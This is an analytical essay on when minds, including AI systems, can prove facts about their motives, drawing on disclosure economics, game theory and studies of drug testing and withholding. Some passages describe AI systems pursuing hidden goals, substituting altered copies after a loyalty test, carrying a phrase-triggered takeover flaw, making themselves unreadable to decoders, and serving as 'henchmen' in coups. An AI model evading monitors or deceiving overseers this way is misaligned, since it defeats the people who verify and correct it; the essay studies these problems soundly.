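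Researchers train probes on lies they already know about, usually because they told the model to lie or set up the situation. No one knows whether a model pursuing a hidden plan of its own would look the same inside. The same gap separates a study volunteer who lies about a ring from a defendant who lies about fraud.

How much an examiner can see of a mind makes a large difference to what the examiner can detect. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried to detect when models had relied on a hint. Some of the models reasoned in words, and others in internal states that nobody can read as text. The type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words. So a mind that stops thinking in words may still be readable, but the audience will need more access to its internals.

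The simplest method is to ask the model. In a personal comment in May 2026, Taylor, who works at the institute, judged that AI systems that deliberately do something bad can usually be caught, sometimes because they admit it. Taylor added that hidden goals can usually be found if the model is aware of them, and that oversight may be unusually easy at present. The requirement that the model be aware of its goals is a large qualification. In 2025 Anthropic planted concepts in the internal activity of its Claude Opus 4.1 model and asked whether it noticed anything odd. It noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. A model that is mistaken about its own motives can sincerely give a wrong account of them, as people can.

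### Was that the same mind?

Suppose the firm tests an AI system on Monday and the results completely convince it. On Tuesday it gives control to a system that claims to be the same one. The owner could have sent an honest substitute to the test, as a student might send a clever friend to sit an exam. Human examiners deal with this by checking a face against a photograph, but a program has no face to check, and a slightly altered copy can behave identically to a perfect one for months.

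The digital fingerprint from the loyalty proof solves part of this. Changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint, so the firm can confirm that the file it tested on Monday is the one the owner promised to use. But on Tuesday the firm receives messages from a program on somebody else's computer, and a matching fingerprint does not show that the tested file produced them. The firm would have to run the system itself, or both sides would need a host they trust, or the computer's chips would have to sign a record of what they had loaded. Each option shifts the trust to somebody or something else. None is impossible, and very capable AI systems might find better methods, though they might also find better ways to pass off a fake.

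The fingerprint must also cover the model's instructions, stored memories and tools, because its behavior depends on them. If a disloyal owner gives a loyal model new instructions, it becomes a different mind for the firm's purposes. The owner may also keep an altered copy elsewhere, and the loyal copy may take orders from the altered one. The firm can verify that the loyal copy is loyal without learning either of these facts.

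### When a good letter stops counting

People have long used observable actions to certify unobservable facts about their minds, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) call "mental proof" in *Undermining Mental Proof*. Their main example is a sincere apology. To write a good one, you have to understand what you did and why it hurt, so the apology is evidence that you do. It also takes effort, which you probably wouldn't make for a friendship you didn't value. An apology fails if it lacks either the understanding or the effort.

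AI weakens both kinds of evidence, because a person who neither understands nor cares can now get a thoughtful apology in seconds. How much evidence remains depends on how much effort AI saves. Suppose forgiveness is worth $100 to each of two people, and writing a good apology takes $40 worth of effort for the one who cares and $150 worth for the one who doesn't. Only the one who cares will write it. If AI reduces the effort to $1 worth for both, both will apologize, and the apology won't show who cares. If AI only halves the effort, to $20 and $75 worth, the person who doesn't care will apologize when forgiveness is worth $100 but not when it is worth $60, so an apology is still evidence of caring when forgiveness is worth less. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI,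 but not when the writer had used it only to fix the spelling.

The loss hurts people without other credentials the most. A student in a country with no working system of accreditation could once show ability and motivation by writing a professor an unusually thoughtful email, and perhaps get a reply. Such an email is no longer evidence of either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo propose clear labels for what AI wrote and wider access to institutions that people trust.

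Employers may well look instead for direct evidence of what applicants are like, even from a mediocre test, because a firm that receives a thousand flawless letters learns almost nothing from them. A good letter used to help applicants who had no such evidence.

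## What if proving is costly or reveals too much?

A firm can take an applicant's silence as a sign of the worst possible score when proof is free. But if proof is costly, an applicant with a fairly good score may also stay silent because proving it isn't worth the cost. Silent applicants then have a range of scores, and unraveling stops before it reaches the lowest scores.

### How far unraveling goes

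Suppose again that every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that the audience pays what it expects the score to be. A proof now costs c, in the same units as the pay. If the minds above some threshold t disclose and the others don't, the silent minds have an average score of t/2, so the audience pays them t/2. A mind that scores exactly t must do equally well either way, because otherwise the threshold would lie somewhere else. It gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by keeping quiet, so

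t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If a proof costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and the lowest fifth stay silent. At first silence is worth 0.5, so only minds above 0.6 gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, silence is worth 0.3, so minds above 0.4 disclose too. The threshold then falls to 0.3, 0.25 and so on, approaching 0.2. If a proof costs 0.5 or more, even a perfect mind gains nothing by disclosing, so everyone stays silent.

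Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied costs of this kind in markets for goods, and the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia studied them for company news a year later. Zhu's (2015) lecture slides, *Discretionary Disclosure*, go through Verrecchia's model. A manager has private news about the value of a firm, and publishing it would cost the firm by helping competitors. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify the cost. Verrecchia proved that there is exactly one threshold above which the manager discloses, that it rises with the cost, and that at zero cost the manager always discloses.

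The cost of disclosure may also fall over time, as when a trade secret goes out of date. The threshold then falls too, and the manager publishes news that was not worth publishing earlier. Likewise, a mind that keeps quiet this year may have a proof that it will be willing to show next year.

### Cheaper proof and cheaper silence

Since t = 2c and silence pays t/2, the audience pays exactly c for silence.

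| Cost of a proof | Share of minds that stay silent | Pay for silence | Spending on proof, averaged over all minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The cost of proving protects silent minds only partly. At a cost of 0.1, a silent mind keeps its exact score private, but the audience knows the score is below 0.2 and pays accordingly. If the cost falls, the pay for silence falls by the same amount, even though the silent minds are no less trustworthy than before.

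More accurate mind-reading would also make silence rarer, even if it cost as much as it does now. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that, with a fixed cost, more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure because withholding it does more harm. Suppose a test is so unreliable that the audience moves its estimate only halfway from 0.5 toward the result. The best result then earns an estimate of 0.75 and the worst 0.25. With only half as much to gain from a good result, two fifths of minds stay silent at a cost of 0.1, instead of the one fifth who would if the test were fully reliable.

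In this example the proofs don't increase total pay, so whatever the minds spend on them is wasted. At a cost of 0.1, the average mind keeps 0.42, compared with 0.5 if nobody could prove anything. Minds that score between 0.2 and 0.6 all buy a proof and end up with less than 0.5.

Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, even when the information has some social value. He found no support for compulsory disclosure and recommended that governments subsidize sales made without disclosure. In our example, a subsidy of 0.4 for silence would be enough to stop disclosure. A silent mind would get 0.9, the same amount a perfect mind would keep after paying for its proof, so no mind would gain by buying one. Jovanovic warned that these results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything.

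A cost can also make the outcome depend on what the firm expects. Suppose proof costs 0.02 in the group where 99 minds score 1 and one scores 0. If everyone stays silent, each mind gets 0.99, and a perfect mind would keep only 0.98 by disclosing. But if the firm expects the perfect minds to disclose, it pays nothing for silence, so they disclose and keep 0.98. Both outcomes are stable, but in the second, 99 minds each give up 0.01 and their privacy so that the firm can identify the one that scores 0.

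### Photographs of used cars

Lewis (2009), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, looked for these effects on eBay Motors, where about three quarters of the vehicles were sold to buyers in another state. These buyers usually couldn't inspect a car before bidding, so they relied on the seller's photographs and description. An extra photo cost the seller only $0.15, but taking and uploading a good set took time. Most buyers saw the car when they picked it up, and a seller who had misrepresented it risked a fraud claim, so the photos were fairly close to verifiable disclosure.

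In more than 80,000 listings, cars with ten photos had prices about 1.75% higher than cars with nine, or roughly $190 on an average car. People with better cars have more to photograph, which could explain the difference, so Lewis looked at dealers who switched to software that made listings easier to produce. These dealers then posted about ten more photos per car than dealers who hadn't switched, and the extra photos seem to have raised their prices. Dealers might have switched when they had better cars to sell, but Lewis found no significant change in the cars' age or mileage. Lewis (2011), the published version, also concludes that the cost of disclosure affects both how much sellers disclose and the prices they get.

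This is good evidence that people disclose more when disclosing is cheaper. It is weaker evidence about what buyers conclude from silence, because Lewis could count the photos but couldn't measure what they revealed.

Sellers can also leave the market, which the minds in the example can't do. Lewis imagines three kinds of car. A good one is worth $2,500 to buyers and $2,000 to its owner, a middling one $1,800 and $1,500, and a lemon $1,100 and $1,000. If proof costs $400, the owner of the good car pays for it, sells, and nets $2,100. The owner of the middling car would net only $1,400 with proof. Without proof, buyers who can't tell it from a lemon would pay the average, $1,450. Both are less than $1,500, so the owner keeps the car, and the only unproven cars on sale are lemons. Fairly trustworthy minds with other options might likewise not apply for jobs where employers expect proof, and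 those employers would be right to think badly of applicants who offered none.

### What a proof costs a mind

Proving things about a mind takes computation. Interviewing ten thousand copies of an em requires enough hardware to run them all, and producing a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly usually takes much more computation than running the program. Proving things also takes time, which matters if the job goes to the first acceptable applicant.

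Theft is a more serious risk for a digital mind than for a person having a brain scan, because the examiner could keep the mind's files. The examiner may then be able to run a copy without the mind's consent, or practice deceiving the copy to find a deception that works on the original. Other people may also disapprove of those who prove their own merits.

Finally, the evidence for a favorable fact may also expose a weakness. Unlike the other drawbacks of proving, this harm may come from the audience. A mind that shows a rival how it works can lose far more than the price of the test.

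### The country with a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries, here called A and B, that are close to war over territory. A proposes a division without knowing whether B's army is weak or strong, and they fight if B rejects it. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and B has a 30% chance of winning if it is weak and 70% if it is strong. B then expects 0.2 from war if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and will accept any share at least that large.

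Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. If A offers 0.6, B always accepts and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, while a strong B fights and A expects 0.2. The low offer gives A an average of 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so A makes it. If B is strong, they fight, although both would have been better off with a deal that gave, for example, 0.7 to B and 0.3 to A.

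A strong B could prevent the war by proving its strength, but it can only do that by admitting A's inspectors, who would also learn which of two places is B's one weak point. Without an inspection, A won't launch a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong B that admitted inspectors would get an offer of 0.6, which is no more than it expects from fighting, and would then suffer the sneak attack as well. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war.

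Unraveling fails here even though the proof is perfectly reliable and A knows B could provide it. A strong B has as much reason to refuse as a weak one, so A learns nothing from the refusal.

An AI system might face the same problem if it could prove its good intentions only by revealing its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out, in an earlier version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, that sharing all the parameters of a neural network could expose exploitable information if the network has no cleanly separated parts. For example, an AI applicant might be perfectly loyal but have a flaw that lets anyone who knows the right phrase take control of it. It would be foolish to hand over its files, even if they would prove its loyalty.

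### Disclosing only to those who have committed

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B admit the inspectors only if A has already committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. B's share could equal its chance of winning a war, which is 0.7 if B is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. When B is strong, both sides do better than they would by fighting, which gives B an expected 0.6 and A an expected 0.2.

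An ordinary promise isn't enough, because A would want to break it as soon as it knew where to attack. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other side's device and then decides what to disclose and how to act. If the other side submitted the agreed device, this device discloses everything and carries out the agreement. Otherwise, it withholds its side's information and punishes the other side.

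DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets that minimum, where efficient means that no player could do better without another doing worse. If a player submits a different device, the others punish it without revealing their secrets, so it can expect no more than the minimum and has no reason to depart from the plan alone.

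The theorem assumes that players can prove their private facts, that their devices bind them and can respond to one another, and that all players trust a shared source of randomness. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems allow this much transparency and commitment. The theorem also shows only that a good outcome is possible. There may be many outcomes that each side could call fair, and the players might commit to different ones.

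The programs could also get stuck in a loop, each waiting to see whether the other will disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program solves this by occasionally cooperating without checking everything, which makes it slightly exploitable. If it does so with 1% probability at each step, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff.

Showing someone your program may reveal your secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box, much like Hanson's safe, in which copies of both agents check each other's commitments and report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out something the other side refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton share the second worry, since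 networks trained separately by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

With conditional disclosure, the job applicant would let a firm inspect its mind only if the firm had verifiably committed not to exploit what it found. That would be better than trusting the firm to behave well. But a firm with a thousand applicants has little reason to accept such terms if most of them will disclose without conditions.

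### Why advanced AIs might still keep secrets

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers why even artificial general intelligences (AIs with broadly human-level abilities or better) might not solve these problems easily. Some facts may be too complicated to prove without great effort. If a whole civilization of AIs' willingness to fight depends on countless details, it may be discoverable only by running resource-intensive simulations of what they would do.

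An AI might also fall behind its rivals while designing a more transparent successor. Early systems might become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. In that case, Clifton thinks they may be little better than humans at avoiding wars caused by private information.

Clifton adds that partial progress could make things worse. An AI that can make its commitments more credible can also make its threats more credible, so it may threaten others more often. A mind that declines to make itself readable therefore isn't necessarily an obstacle to peace.

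### Does a narrow proof take away the excuse?

If B could prove the strength of its army without revealing the weak point, it would not need A's commitment. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that unraveling then resumes, because a strong B proves its strength and A concludes that a silent B is weak. The narrow proof keeps the location of the weak point secret, but a weak B can no longer hide its weakness by saying that an inspection would reveal that location.

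The same thing happens to job applicants. Suppose half of all minds can prove their scores at a cost of 0.1. For the other half, the proof would also expose an unrelated weakness, which raises the cost to 0.5. The firm can't tell which half a mind is in. Minds with the lower cost stay silent if they score below 0.46, and minds with the higher cost stay silent if they score below 0.86. The average silent mind scores about 0.36, so the firm pays every silent mind about 0.36. Many of the silent minds are quite trustworthy, which raises the pay of the less trustworthy ones.

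Now suppose a narrow proof reduces everyone's cost of disclosure to 0.1. A silent mind's pay then falls from 0.36 to 0.1. A mind that scores 0.8 and used to stay silent for fear of exposure is much better off, since it can prove its score and keep 0.7. A mind that scores 0.3 used to get 0.36 by staying silent. Its best option now is to disclose, which reveals its score and leaves it with only 0.2. It loses even if it never had a weakness to protect, because its earlier pay depended on higher-scoring minds having good reasons to stay silent.

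The narrow proof also hurts a mind that objects to inspection in principle. Suppose such a mind scores 0.8 and would give up 0.5 to avoid being examined. If few others share its objection, silence still yields only about 0.1, while disclosure yields 0.2 after subtracting the cost of the proof and the distress of being examined, so the mind discloses. Before the narrow proof existed, it could have stayed silent and received 0.36, and the firm could not have told its objection from an ordinary fear of exposure.

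The excuse is weaker when the proof reveals little beyond the fact in question. Clifton notes that it may be difficult to limit what a disclosure reveals. An applicant can still reasonably refuse a loyalty test that would also expose its clients' secrets, or its willingness to report a crime. But it would have to explain this to the firm, and a disloyal applicant could give the same explanation.

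## What happens to minds that cannot produce a proof?

Some applicants would gladly take a loyalty test, but no test works on them. If the firm could see this, it would treat them as average. But a disloyal applicant who took the test and did badly can also claim that no test works on it, and the firm usually can't check.

### Hiding among minds with no proof

This doubt stops unraveling even when proof is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, which would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. Fear of helping competitors can't explain this reluctance. Dye's explanation was that the manager might not have a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended this explanation. Investors who hear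 nothing can't tell whether the manager has no information or bad news, so some managers with bad news stay silent.

Suppose again that every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that the audience pays what it expects the score to be. A share q of minds can prove their scores for free. The rest can prove nothing, not even that they have no proof. Whether a mind can prove its score does not depend on what the score is.

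If t is the disclosure threshold, the silent minds are of two kinds. Those without proof make up 1 − q of all minds and average 1/2. Those hiding a proof make up qt of all minds and average t/2. A mind that scores exactly t must do equally well either way, so silence must pay t:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / (1 − q + qt).

This simplifies to qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − q, the solution is

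t = s/(1 + s).

For 1,000 minds, it gives these results:

| Minds that can prove their score | Minds with no proof | Minds hiding a proof | Pay for silence | Average loss of a mind with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 207 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 900 | 100 | 216 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 990 | 10 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The minds with no proof have an average trustworthiness of 0.5 in every row, but the audience trusts them less in each successive row because more of the other minds can prove things. In the last row, only 10 of the silent minds have no proof, and the other 90 are withholding theirs. The audience can't tell the two groups apart, so it rates even a perfect mind among the 10 at 0.09.

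The audience doesn't gain from this, since it gives the silent minds what they are worth on average. Whatever the minds without proof lose goes to the low scorers who also stay silent. In the last row, ten minds lose an average of 0.41 each, and ninety gain an average of about 0.045 each.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that this threshold also gives silent minds, including all those with no proof, the lowest pay that any threshold could. If every mind with a proof showed it, only minds without one would be silent, and the audience would pay them 0.5. If no mind showed its proof, the audience would again pay 0.5. But a mind with a proof hides it only when its score is below what the audience pays silent minds, so each one that hides lowers the average score of the silent group. The hiding stops at the score where one more silent mind would begin to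 raise that average.

Peppet describes a company, Global Rainmakers, that expected something similar as it installed iris scanners at banks, medical centers and bus stops across León, Mexico. Convicted criminals would have to enroll first, and the company thought others would volunteer for the convenience. "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help," its chief development officer said, adding that opting out would put more of a flag on a person. Someone whose eyes the scanner couldn't read would presumably be flagged in the same way.

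A hidden proof may come out later. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn some bad news on their own, a manager may respond with information showing that things are not as bad as they fear. The manager then looks better than the bad news suggested, but has also revealed having had something to disclose all along. A mind would be in the same position if it said in March that no test worked on it, then answered an accusation in April with a test result from February.

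### Who would have no proof?

People without brain interfaces would probably be the largest group of minds that cannot produce a proof at first. They might be able to show that they have no implant, in which case the audience would value them at 0.5, the average for people like them. That is much better than 0.09, but it may not get them a job. Suppose ten minds apply for one post, nine can prove their scores, and the firm hires whichever applicant it expects to be best. The tenth gets the job only if all nine score below 0.5, which happens 1 time in 512, even though it is the best of the ten 1 time in 10.

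AI systems built before anyone tried to make them readable would have the same trouble, and so would new systems whose design makes them hard to interpret. The audience may know which design a system uses and may have some experience with it. If older systems are less trustworthy, they deserve part of the penalty as a group, but a system that is better than others of its kind still can't show it.

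Some minds could take the test, but it would measure them inaccurately. A brain decoder trained on healthy volunteers may work poorly on someone who has had a stroke. The person's result would then be unclear, and the firm may suspect that they spoiled the scan on purpose.

Some honest minds also fail because the test makes mistakes. With the 90% accurate test from earlier, 99 safe minds failed along with 9 dangerous ones, so a silent mind had about an 8% chance of being dangerous. Suppose there are also 1,000 minds, ten of them dangerous, that never had access to the test. If the firm can't tell these from the minds that failed, it faces 1,108 silent minds, of which 19 are dangerous, and the risk is about 1.7%. This helps the 99 safe minds that failed but hurts the untested ones, whose true risk is only 1%. As more of the untested minds get access to the test, the risk the firm assigns to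 the 99 rises back toward 8%.

### Drug tests and Black workers

The spread of drug testing in the United States shows what can happen when people gain a way to prove something they couldn't prove before. The share of workplaces with at least 50 employees that tested for drugs rose from 16% in 1988 to 48% in 1993. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, found that this probably helped Black workers, although many people had assumed it hurt them.

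In national surveys from 1990 to 2006, 12% of Black respondents and 13% of white respondents reported using drugs in the past month. But in a 1989 survey that Wozniak's 2014 working paper cites, 95% of respondents described the typical drug user as Black. A Black job applicant who didn't use drugs could say so, but had no good way to prove it.

Fourteen states encouraged employers to test, for example with rebates on workplace injury insurance or limits on their legal liability. Seven restricted testing, and the rest were neutral. Wozniak used survey data from 1980 to 2010 to compare what happened to different groups of workers after their state passed a law on testing. The surveys didn't ask whether an employer tested, so she looked at industries where testing was common, such as mining, transportation and government.

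After a state passed a pro-drug-testing law, the share of less-educated Black men working in these industries rose by 7% to 10% compared with states without such a law, and by up to 30% compared with states that restricted testing. Their wages rose by 3% to 4% compared with the first group of states and by about 12% compared with the second. Wozniak told Mic for *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing* that the overall employment rate of Black men didn't change. They moved into better jobs, mostly at larger firms. In the states that restricted testing, employers seem to have hired white women instead.

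The smaller estimates are probably safer, because it isn't clear that the restrictive laws reduced testing much. Wozniak also couldn't tell whether employers had been overestimating drug use among Black applicants or knew less about them than about white applicants, though a test would help in either case.

This was also not quite unraveling, because employers demanded the tests. Applicants could later volunteer test results. Peppet mentions a website with a "resume enhancement" feature that let people arrange their own drug test and add the verified result to their record.

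The study is still the best reason to want proof to spread. The silent group had included many people whom employers wrongly thought worse than average, and a cheap test let some of them prove they didn't use drugs. Drug tests suited this purpose because they rarely fail someone who hasn't used drugs, although they miss many who have. A loyalty test that failed one in ten honest minds would leave many honest minds unable to prove their loyalty, and employers would have a new reason to distrust them.

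### People who leave a question blank

In the examples so far, the audience never values a silent mind below the lowest possible score, but real people sometimes do. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge those who withhold answers.

*Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* (Akpan, 2016) describes a study in which 178 people imagined that they were employers choosing between two applicants. Both applicants were asked for the lowest grade they had ever received. One admitted to an F, and the other chose not to answer. An F is the lowest possible grade, so the second applicant's could not have been worse. Even so, 89% chose the applicant with the F. They thought that both had probably failed something, but they trusted the one who admitted it.

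The experiments on dating had similar results. Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information* describes two questionnaires about misdeeds such as stealing and insurance fraud. One potential date gave the same answer to all five questions, while the other gave that answer to three and chose not to answer two. Nearly 80% of people preferred the one who answered every question. In a version with 126 people, 64% still preferred that date even when the answers included an admission of frequently not telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease.

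These results could reflect rational judgment, because the employers were judging candor as well as grades, and a refusal is evidence about candor. A firm hiring someone to guard its clients' keys might reasonably care more about candor than about an old exam. But this makes things harder for a mind that refuses on principle. Unraveling theory predicts that the audience will assume the worst about the fact it withholds, and these audiences also thought less of the refuser's character.

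A mind that has no proof isn't refusing to provide it, and one experiment tested a similar situation. Participants saw potential dates' answers to questions about good deeds, such as giving blood. They felt warmer toward people whose answers were missing because of a computer error than toward people who had chosen not to answer, but they still preferred people with complete answers. So even an excuse that people have no reason to doubt helps only partly. The minds in the table also have an excuse, but any mind that is hiding something can give the same one.

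Most of these choices were hypothetical, and people may be harsher when they see two candidates side by side. But in a game with real money, players also sent less of their $5 to partners who had declined to answer some personal questions.

The people who withhold answers don't seem to expect this. When 103 people imagined that they had smoked marijuana and were asked about drug use on a job application, 70% chose to leave the question blank. A similar group, imagining that they were employers, preferred applicants who said yes over those who left it blank.

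### A diary that its author cannot open

In 1996 a television interviewer asked Hillary Clinton whether she was keeping a diary. "Heavens no! It would get subpoenaed," she answered. Miller and Gao (2001), in *Creating A Subpoena-Proof Diary*, start from this exchange and argue that a law against reading a president's diary without permission would not solve the problem. If people knew the diary existed, a president in trouble would have to release it or let everyone assume it contained the worst. The president is safe only if people know that she cannot release it.

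They propose that the author encrypt the diary and hide the key in a mathematical puzzle that takes years to solve. Solving it means squaring a number, dividing by another number n and keeping the remainder, then doing the same to the remainder, perhaps trillions of times. The author disguises the key by adding the final result to it. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. But n is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows them can find the final result almost immediately. The author uses the primes to set the puzzle and then destroys them. By Miller and Gao's estimate, a diary that must stay shut for 8 years would take about 4 hours to open if historians waited 30 years to begin, or 9 months if they waited only 10.

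The lock depends on forecasts of computing power. Miller and Gao suggested primes of about 300 bits, which make a 600-bit n, and they thought it would be centuries before anyone could factor a number that size. Mathematicians factored a 640-bit number in 2005. Larger primes would fix this, but anyone who seals something for decades is guessing what future mathematicians will be able to do.

Digital minds could seal themselves by deleting the records that examiners would want, or by altering themselves until no decoder worked on them. Whether this protects them depends on what they knew when they did it. Suppose a president seals every diary entry from her first day in office onward, before there is any scandal. People can conclude little from this about a scandal in year three. If she instead seals the diary on the day the accusations appear, they can conclude a lot, because she could have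 read it first and would have published it if it had cleared her. Sealing it at that point is a form of silence, and it unravels in the same way. In the example with five minds, the mind with a score of 100 wouldn't seal itself, so the one with 75 wouldn't either.

Choosing early to seal a diary should raise less suspicion than choosing early to become unreadable. On her first day, a president doesn't know what will happen in year three, so she has nothing to hide in her diary yet. But a mind that already plans to rob its next employer has a stronger reason to become unreadable than a mind with no such plan. The audience could reasonably hold even an early choice against the mind, unless many minds make that choice for ordinary reasons, such as cost or fear of theft.

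The author must also show that the primes are gone. She can publish the puzzle, but she can't prove she didn't write the key down first. A mind that says it has no readable backup has the same difficulty.

### Choosing not to find out

A mind could also lack a proof because it never took the test. Suppose the minds in the worked example don't already know their scores, but each can learn its own from a private test that costs 0.1. If nobody takes the test, everyone gets 0.5. But a mind that takes it secretly can show any score above 0.5 and keep quiet about a lower one. This yields 0.625 on average, or 0.525 after paying for the test, so every mind takes it. Once the audience expects this, a mind that stays silent gets 0. All the minds end up paying to learn and reveal their scores, and they average 0.4 instead of 0.5.

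Suppose that anyone who takes the test must publish the result, and nobody can hide it. The audience then knows that a silent mind took no test, and pays it 0.5. Taking the test would yield 0.5 on average, minus the cost, so nobody takes it. Under this rule, every mind would keep its privacy and have an extra 0.1.

In a 1985 model by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, summarized in Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024), a seller can either get full, verifiable information about a product or stay ignorant. If sellers are allowed to hide bad results, buyers won't believe that a silent seller is ignorant, so the seller might as well test. If sellers must publish whatever they find, buyers can believe that a silent seller is ignorant. Joseph Farrell and Steven Shavell studied the case where the information is costly to get, and Shavell found that sellers who are allowed to hide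 bad results have too much reason to look for good ones.

In Escudé's model, the sender chooses what to investigate, and the audience doesn't see the choice. If the sender can prove news better than what the audience already expects, the audience learns everything the sender has learned. The sender can influence the audience only by staying ignorant of some things. A mind in this position could decide which questions to ask about itself, but it couldn't keep the answers private.

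It would help if a mind could certify that it had found nothing. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) includes an example in which the sender gathers evidence only if learning costs little and certification costs are small but not too small. When certification costs less than that, the sender certifies its position without gathering evidence, because learning more could turn out well or badly and would gain it nothing on average.

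All of this assumes that the sender initially knows no more than the audience. That may be true of a seller with an untested product or a person who has never had their genes sequenced, but it is less plausible for loyalty. People can be wrong about their own motives, but an employee who has already found a buyer for their employer's client list knows they are disloyal, and will be more eager than others to avoid being tested.

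### Helping minds that have nothing to show

The most direct remedy is to let minds prove that they have no proof. An independent laboratory might try every known decoder on a mind and certify that none works. The audience would then pay that mind 0.5. But if only some of the minds without proof were certified, the rest would be paid less than before. Suppose 900 of 1,000 minds can prove their scores, and the other 100 are each paid 0.24. If 50 of those 100 get a certificate of inability, their pay rises to 0.5. The remaining 50 now make up a smaller part of the silent group, so their pay falls to 0.19.

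A certificate worth 0.5 would also attract minds that score below 0.5, because they could make themselves unreadable and then truthfully pass the laboratory's examination. So the laboratory would have to certify that a mind had never been readable, or at least had not made itself unreadable on purpose. That is much harder to establish than whether a decoder works today.

Even imperfect knowledge of who has evidence reduces hiding. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received any information.

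Courts face a related problem when a suspect won't unlock a phone and may not know the password. *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2018) argues that an American suspect should be able to refuse unless the government can show independently that the suspect knows the password. This puts the burden of proof on the party that doubts the excuse. An employer who doubts an applicant has no such burden and can hire somebody else.

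Another approach is to punish minds that hide a proof. Kartik and colleagues call this a concealment cost and give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If 900 of 1,000 minds can prove their scores, and hiding a proof leads to an expected fine of 0.3, the score below which minds hide their proofs falls from 0.24 to about 0.05. Because far fewer minds hide, the pay for silent minds rises from 0.24 to 0.35. Kartik and colleagues also find that with such a cost, each informant discloses more when there are other informants, such as a former employer. But someone has to find the hidden proofs, and a mind fined for hiding a proof it never had is worse off than before.

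Minds that can't prove their motives might instead start with small responsibilities and build up a record. But the audience may not be able to see when that record began. Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers new hedge funds, which trade privately for a while before they accept outside investors. Only the manager knows when this period began, so the manager can leave out a bad start and show only the recent returns. In Jiang's model, funds with long histories sometimes show even the poor early returns, because a younger fund can't imitate a record that long. A young fund's short record looks just like an old fund's record with the beginning removed. Similarly, a month-old AI system would look much like a year-old one hiding eleven bad months, unless someone reliable had recorded the date it was made.

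Subsidized testing most helps the minds it reaches. Suppose that a subsidy raises the number that can prove their scores from 900 in 1,000 to 990. The 90 minds that gain a proof go from 0.24 each to an average of about 0.50. Wozniak found this kind of improvement, and some of the states she studied had in effect subsidized testing by giving employers insurance rebates. The 10 minds that no test can read fall from 0.24 to 0.09. A government could use part of the others' gains to compensate them, but it would first have to distinguish them from the 90 of the 990 that falsely claim they can't prove their scores.

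## What if audiences disagree about which facts are favorable?

Suppose a mind can prove that it will carry out any order its employer gives. The owner of a shipping company likes this because she is tired of staff who argue. A bank turns the same mind down because its directors worry that a crooked manager, or someone with a manager's password, could order it to empty the accounts.

Everyone in the earlier examples wanted a high score, so the highest scorers were always eager to leave the silent group. When the trait is obedience, it isn't obvious who would leave first.

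The bank's worry is common in writing about AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to whoever directs them and will break the law for that person's benefit. A tax agency staffed by henchmen could audit its leaders' political opponents without leaving any record of a decision to do so. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that the leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone planning a coup would value proof of that loyalty highly, though it would alarm everyone else. Not all developers want unconditional obedience either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model to accept human oversight but not to obey anyone blindly, including Anthropic.

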